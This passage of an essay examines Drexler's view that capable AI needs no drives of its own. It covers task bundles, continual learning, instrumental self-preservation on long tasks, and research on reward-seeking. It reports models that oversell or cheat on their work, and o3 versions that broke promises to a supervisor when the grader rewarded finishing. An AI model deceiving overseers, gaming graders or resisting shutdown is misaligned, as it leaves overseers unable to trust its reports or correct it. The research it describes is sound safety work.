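The reliability calculation helps explain both the low start and the rapid rise. If every project had 20 independent steps, a success rate of 2.5 per cent would require each step to go right 83 per cent of the time, and a rate of 41.3 per cent would require 96 per cent. A moderate improvement at each step therefore greatly increases the share of whole projects that succeed. Real projects are less regular than this, and a customer may reject one for a single flaw that does not correspond to any listed step.

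The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu describe jobs as weak or strong bundles of tasks. In a weak bundle, an employer can give some tasks to AI and leave the rest to a person without losing much. A bookkeeper, for example, can hand off typing invoices to AI. In a strong bundle, the tasks depend on each other so heavily that one worker has to keep the whole job, perhaps with AI's help. For example, a barrister who hasn't read the case papers will struggle to question a witness, even with an excellent summary.

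Suppose a job consists of ten one-hour tasks, and AI can do six of them in almost no time. Giving those six to the AI saves four hours if a person needs 20 minutes to explain each task and check the result, but it wastes an hour if they need 70 minutes, even if the AI does every task perfectly. Scores on isolated tasks leave out this handover time, so they can make a collection of services look more useful than it is.

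Better AI can make handovers easier by asking good questions and explaining its work clearly. It can also avoid them by doing the entire job, as the agents in the Remote Labor Index try to do. Drexler's services suit weak bundles because separate systems can take over the tasks one at a time. For a strong bundle, the AI system that replaces the worker has to do most of the tasks itself or understand them well enough to direct the services that do them.

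## Separating ability from learning, drives and agency

Besides combining skills such as translation and chess, human intelligence combines learning, ability, drives and agency in one person. A nurse who learns to read a heart trace also uses the skill, wants the patient to live, and decides when to call a doctor. Many people expect the same of advanced AI and picture it as a being with plans of its own. A crane lifts without wanting anything, but it doesn't think either, so we can't tell from physical machines whether a very capable mind could work without wants.

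### Learning and competence

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that people use "intelligent" for two properties. They call children intelligent because of what they can learn, and experts intelligent because of what they can do. A later essay, *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, gives the example of an adult with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories but may still perform at a high level.

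The best-known patient with this condition, Henry Molaison, shows that there is more than one kind of learning. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer remember new facts or events for long. But over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he did not remember practising.

AI developers deliberately separate learning from competence. They train a model, test it, and then run many copies whose weights no longer change, so each copy can use the skills from training without training further. Drexler considers such systems more stable and easier to manage than the self-modifying machines in much of the literature on AI risk, because developers control what the systems learn and can test the result before use.

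The separation is less complete than this suggests. A model's output depends on its weights, *w*, and on its context, *c*, which is all the text and images it is working from at the moment:

output = *f*(*w*, *c*)

Training changes *w*. If a user explains a firm's rules for expenses, only *c* changes, but the model can apply those rules until the conversation ends. It has learned the rules while its weights stayed fixed. The learning lasts longer if software saves notes and adds them to later conversations. Preserving earlier reasoning also helped GPT-6 Astra do far better on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Much of its competence at them therefore came from learning during play.

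Some systems could also keep training while in use. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) describes "fleet learning", in which many copies of a system share updates based on their pooled experience. Developers could still test each update before releasing it, but not if each copy changed its own weights during use.

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. He rejects the separation altogether, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that "all learning is continual" and that having a goal is a central part of the mind. He and Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They reason that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an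 agent's picture of it will always need correcting.

This is a good reason to want systems that keep learning, but it doesn't show that competence requires continual learning. Models with fixed weights already solve research problems in mathematics and physics. They are weak at jobs that keep changing, and developers have not fully solved this problem. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Beren Millidge was asked why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036 and said, in part, that continual learning might turn out to be extremely hard.

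If developers do solve it, testing before release will become less informative. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a model's motivations could change during use, for example through context that several copies share, so its motivations on the first day may not reliably predict later ones.

### What evolution selects and what developers select

Drexler argues that humans combine ability with drives because of how natural selection works, and that AI development selects for something else. The table compares the two processes.

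| Process | What varies | What selection favours | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution of animals | Genes | Animals that survive and breed | Genes, from parent to offspring |
| Training a model | Weights | Changes that improve performance on training tasks | The adjusted weights |
| AI research | Network designs, training methods and data | Whatever produces more useful models | Published ideas, shared code and data |

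An animal that dies before it breeds passes on no genes, so every ability that animals have today evolved in an unbroken line of ancestors that also kept themselves alive long enough to breed. But selection favours self-preservation only as far as it helps genes spread. Pacific salmon, for example, stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die. This fits Drexler's principle that the nature of the selection determines the nature of what emerges.

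No copy of the model has to survive anything during training. The algorithm uses the error from a failed attempt to work out how to change the weights. Developers also copy useful designs between unrelated systems, whereas evolution could not copy wings from birds to bats. Developers don't select a system for its own continued existence at any of these levels. Drexler concludes that AI has "responsive agency" by default, meaning that it applies its abilities when someone gives it a task or a role.

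He compares this with breeding domestic animals, which people selected for work, docility or milk. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because selecting dogs for usefulness didn't remove the hunger and fear they inherited from wolves. Language models don't descend from animals, but they learn from text written by people, who have drives of their own.

Drexler accepts that AI systems can acquire goals, including survival, through imitation of people, reinforcement learning, design choices or economic competition. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that developers can change, whereas drives are fundamental to how an animal works. His argument therefore supports the claim that AI systems don't need goals of their own to be capable, which is narrower than the claim in the essay's title.

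### Motives from text and from long tasks

Human writing is full of characters who seek power, fear death and pursue long-term plans. A model that learns to predict this writing has to learn how such characters think. Drexler argues that the patterns it learns this way appear only in certain contexts and are easier to modify than an animal's drives.

They may be harder to modify than he implies. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that descriptions of AI in the initial training text affect how well the resulting model's behaviour matches people's intentions. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Traits can also pass between models. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions from its written reasoning, even though researchers had removed every case in which the teacher acted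 on them. The last column of the table should therefore include dispositions that nobody chose to pass on.

Long tasks could encourage drives in another way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that self-preservation and resources would help an agent reach almost any final goal. Drexler replies that the argument applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to every system intelligent enough to reason about them. But developers now train models to pursue goals over many hours, which makes the models more likely to meet that condition.

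Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each hour that someone switches an agent off. The agent will finish a one-hour task 99 per cent of the time, but a 100-hour task only

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37 per cent of the time. An agent that could prevent these interruptions would gain 1 percentage point on the short task and 63 on the long one. Training would reward this only if it included interruptions that the agent could prevent. Developers could also give full marks for stopping on request, which would remove the incentive.

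Current models don't behave much like agents fiercely determined to finish. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one researcher's experience that they often stop early, claim to have finished, and oversell their work, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. The researcher also finds that they quite often cheat on very difficult, long-running tasks. These observations are informal, but the behavior seems more like an effort to make the work look good than a survival drive.

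### Tools and agents

Even if capable systems need no drives, competition might favour those that act for themselves, as the writer Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only gives people information or advice, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools commercially because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argued that they would become more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

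A broken cable illustrates the point about data. Suppose one of the cable's 1,024 sections is broken, and a test at any joint shows whether current reaches that joint. A system that chooses where to test can find the broken section in 10 tests by halving the possibilities each time. A system that receives readings from random joints usually needs one from the joint on each side of the break, which takes about 1,500 readings on average.

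However, the system that finds the fault needs very little freedom, since it only chooses tests on one cable and stops when it has located the break. Drexler answered a similar challenge this way in 2018, when a questioner suggested that a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more competitive. He agreed that agents were useful, and said the question was "what kind and for what scope". A self-driving car plans and acts, but only to complete a journey. In his services model, such agents are among the products, and the model does not need a single central agent.

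Drexler adds in a later essay that the limits should apply to an agent's authority and resources rather than its ability. He expects leaders to keep making the important decisions because they won't want to give up power, and because strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for them to choose.

This works well where a decision can wait, but less well in defending a computer network, where an attacker may act within seconds. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* goes further and calls the value of powerful agents "surprisingly small", on the grounds that other ways to organise intelligence are equally capable. That is the weakest part of the reply, because if it were true, companies would face little commercial pressure to build such agents. Many of today's coding agents fit his description, since they start on request, work with limited permissions and stop. But their owners set those limits and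 have a reason to loosen them if they are losing to a faster rival.

In 2018, Drexler also doubted that training one system on everything made sense. He asked what reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots. Developers have since avoided the problem by giving each task its own grader. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of training environments for agents at about a million. Each environment is a task with a setting and a way of scoring the result, and they have little in common except that they are scored. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning now generally uses more computation than the initial training on text.

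### A test for reward-seeking

A model that does well in all these environments may have learned to do what people intend, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a way to tell them apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a capability-only training run without safety training. They changed what each version had learned about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed to match.

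The researchers fine-tuned the models on invented news articles, style guides and other documents, because models often suspect a test when the instructions simply state the grader's preference. Some documents said, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code, and others said that users preferred double ones. A second copy of the model received documents with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents described what the parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour.

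The conflict between the parties is essential. A model that learned only that its grader liked single quotation marks might assume that users liked them too, and use them to please the users. With two opposed preferences, the measure is

grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If one copy used single quotation marks in 80 per cent of its programs and the other in 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap.

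The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, included as a comparison that should matter little. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies for each stage, one for each combination of three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Their responses to conflicts between the other parties changed much less, so they hadn't simply become more responsive to everybody's preferences. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

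In a further experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
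|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to deceive the supervisor. Information that the grader valued honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A good score on a test of honesty may therefore mean only that the model expects the grader to reward honesty. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test, which put pressure on the model to falsify reports to a regulator.

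Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on its tests, and this version had an average grader gap of 86 points on one choice of coding style, compared with 33 for the original. The same kind of training raised the gap for a second model, Kimi K2.5, only from 2 points to 15. The method also worked on models the researchers had trained to please one particular party, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

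The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find the effect. Olmo may have had much less of this training than o3, or the effect may depend on the kind of tasks. The o3 versions also hadn't gone through the safety training that developers normally add before release.

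These findings fit part of Drexler's account well. He expected selection to produce systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want, and considered this a greater danger than machines competing to survive. But the late version of o3 satisfied its grader at the expense of the company that was supposed to direct it. The experiment also can't show whether the model treats reward as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal, since both would produce the same gap.

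### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical account of why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. Its framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that if total computation stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

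A much simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a model can score well in each environment either by using a trick that works only there or by reward-seeking, that is, working out what the grader wants, which works everywhere. Each trick starts with a strength of 0.01, and reward-seeking starts at 0.000001. Each round of training in an environment doubles the strength of every strategy that works there, and there are 20 rounds in total.

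| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Final strength of each trick | Final strength of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,486 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 1.05 |

Reward-seeking always gets 20 doublings, while each trick gets fewer as the number of environments grows. With four environments, reward-seeking overtakes the tricks despite starting 10,000 times weaker. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which more varied training could make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking.

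In real training, if a trick already earns the maximum reward in an environment, reward-seeking can't improve on it there. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* points out that a model may also learn separate policies for environments it can tell apart, or keep switching strategies as training changes. What a model learns to pursue also depends on what stands out in its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and found that conspicuous features strongly influenced how agents behaved in new environments. A grader may be conspicuous in a coding task with visible tests, but much less so in an ordinary conversation.

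Another reason to expect reward-seeking, given in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, is that it needs few steps of reasoning. A model that wanted to survive for some distant purpose would first have to work out that high scores would help it survive, whereas a model that aims at high scores can skip that step. If this is right, reinforcement learning is more likely to produce something like a desire for high scores than something like an animal's drive to stay alive.

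### Breadth of ability and drives

The same calculation applies to arithmetic, planning and checking one's work, which are also useful in many environments, so varied training should favour them too. Developers who use varied training to make a model more broadly capable may therefore also make it more inclined to seek reward. This link comes from the training method and doesn't show that broad ability requires drives. A language model has already learned a great deal about law, chemistry and history before reinforcement learning begins.

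Breadth also contributes because a model can't aim to satisfy a grader without some representation of one. A chess program that learns by playing against itself has no such representation, however well it plays. A general-purpose model has learned from its training text how companies train and test AI, and can use that knowledge to guess what a grader will check.

Reward-seeking differs from hunger or fear, which an animal carries into every situation. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that may be strong in one kind of task and weak in another. It also gives a model no clear direction when its work is not being graded, so good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence of how the model will behave unsupervised.

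Dividing AI into separate services would remove only some of these pressures. A translator trained only on translation would have less varied training and might have no information about graders. But a company that made its translator by distilling a general model could pass on that model's dispositions along with its vocabulary. And o3's tendency to side with its grader appeared in ordinary programming tasks, the sort of bounded work that a specialised service would do.
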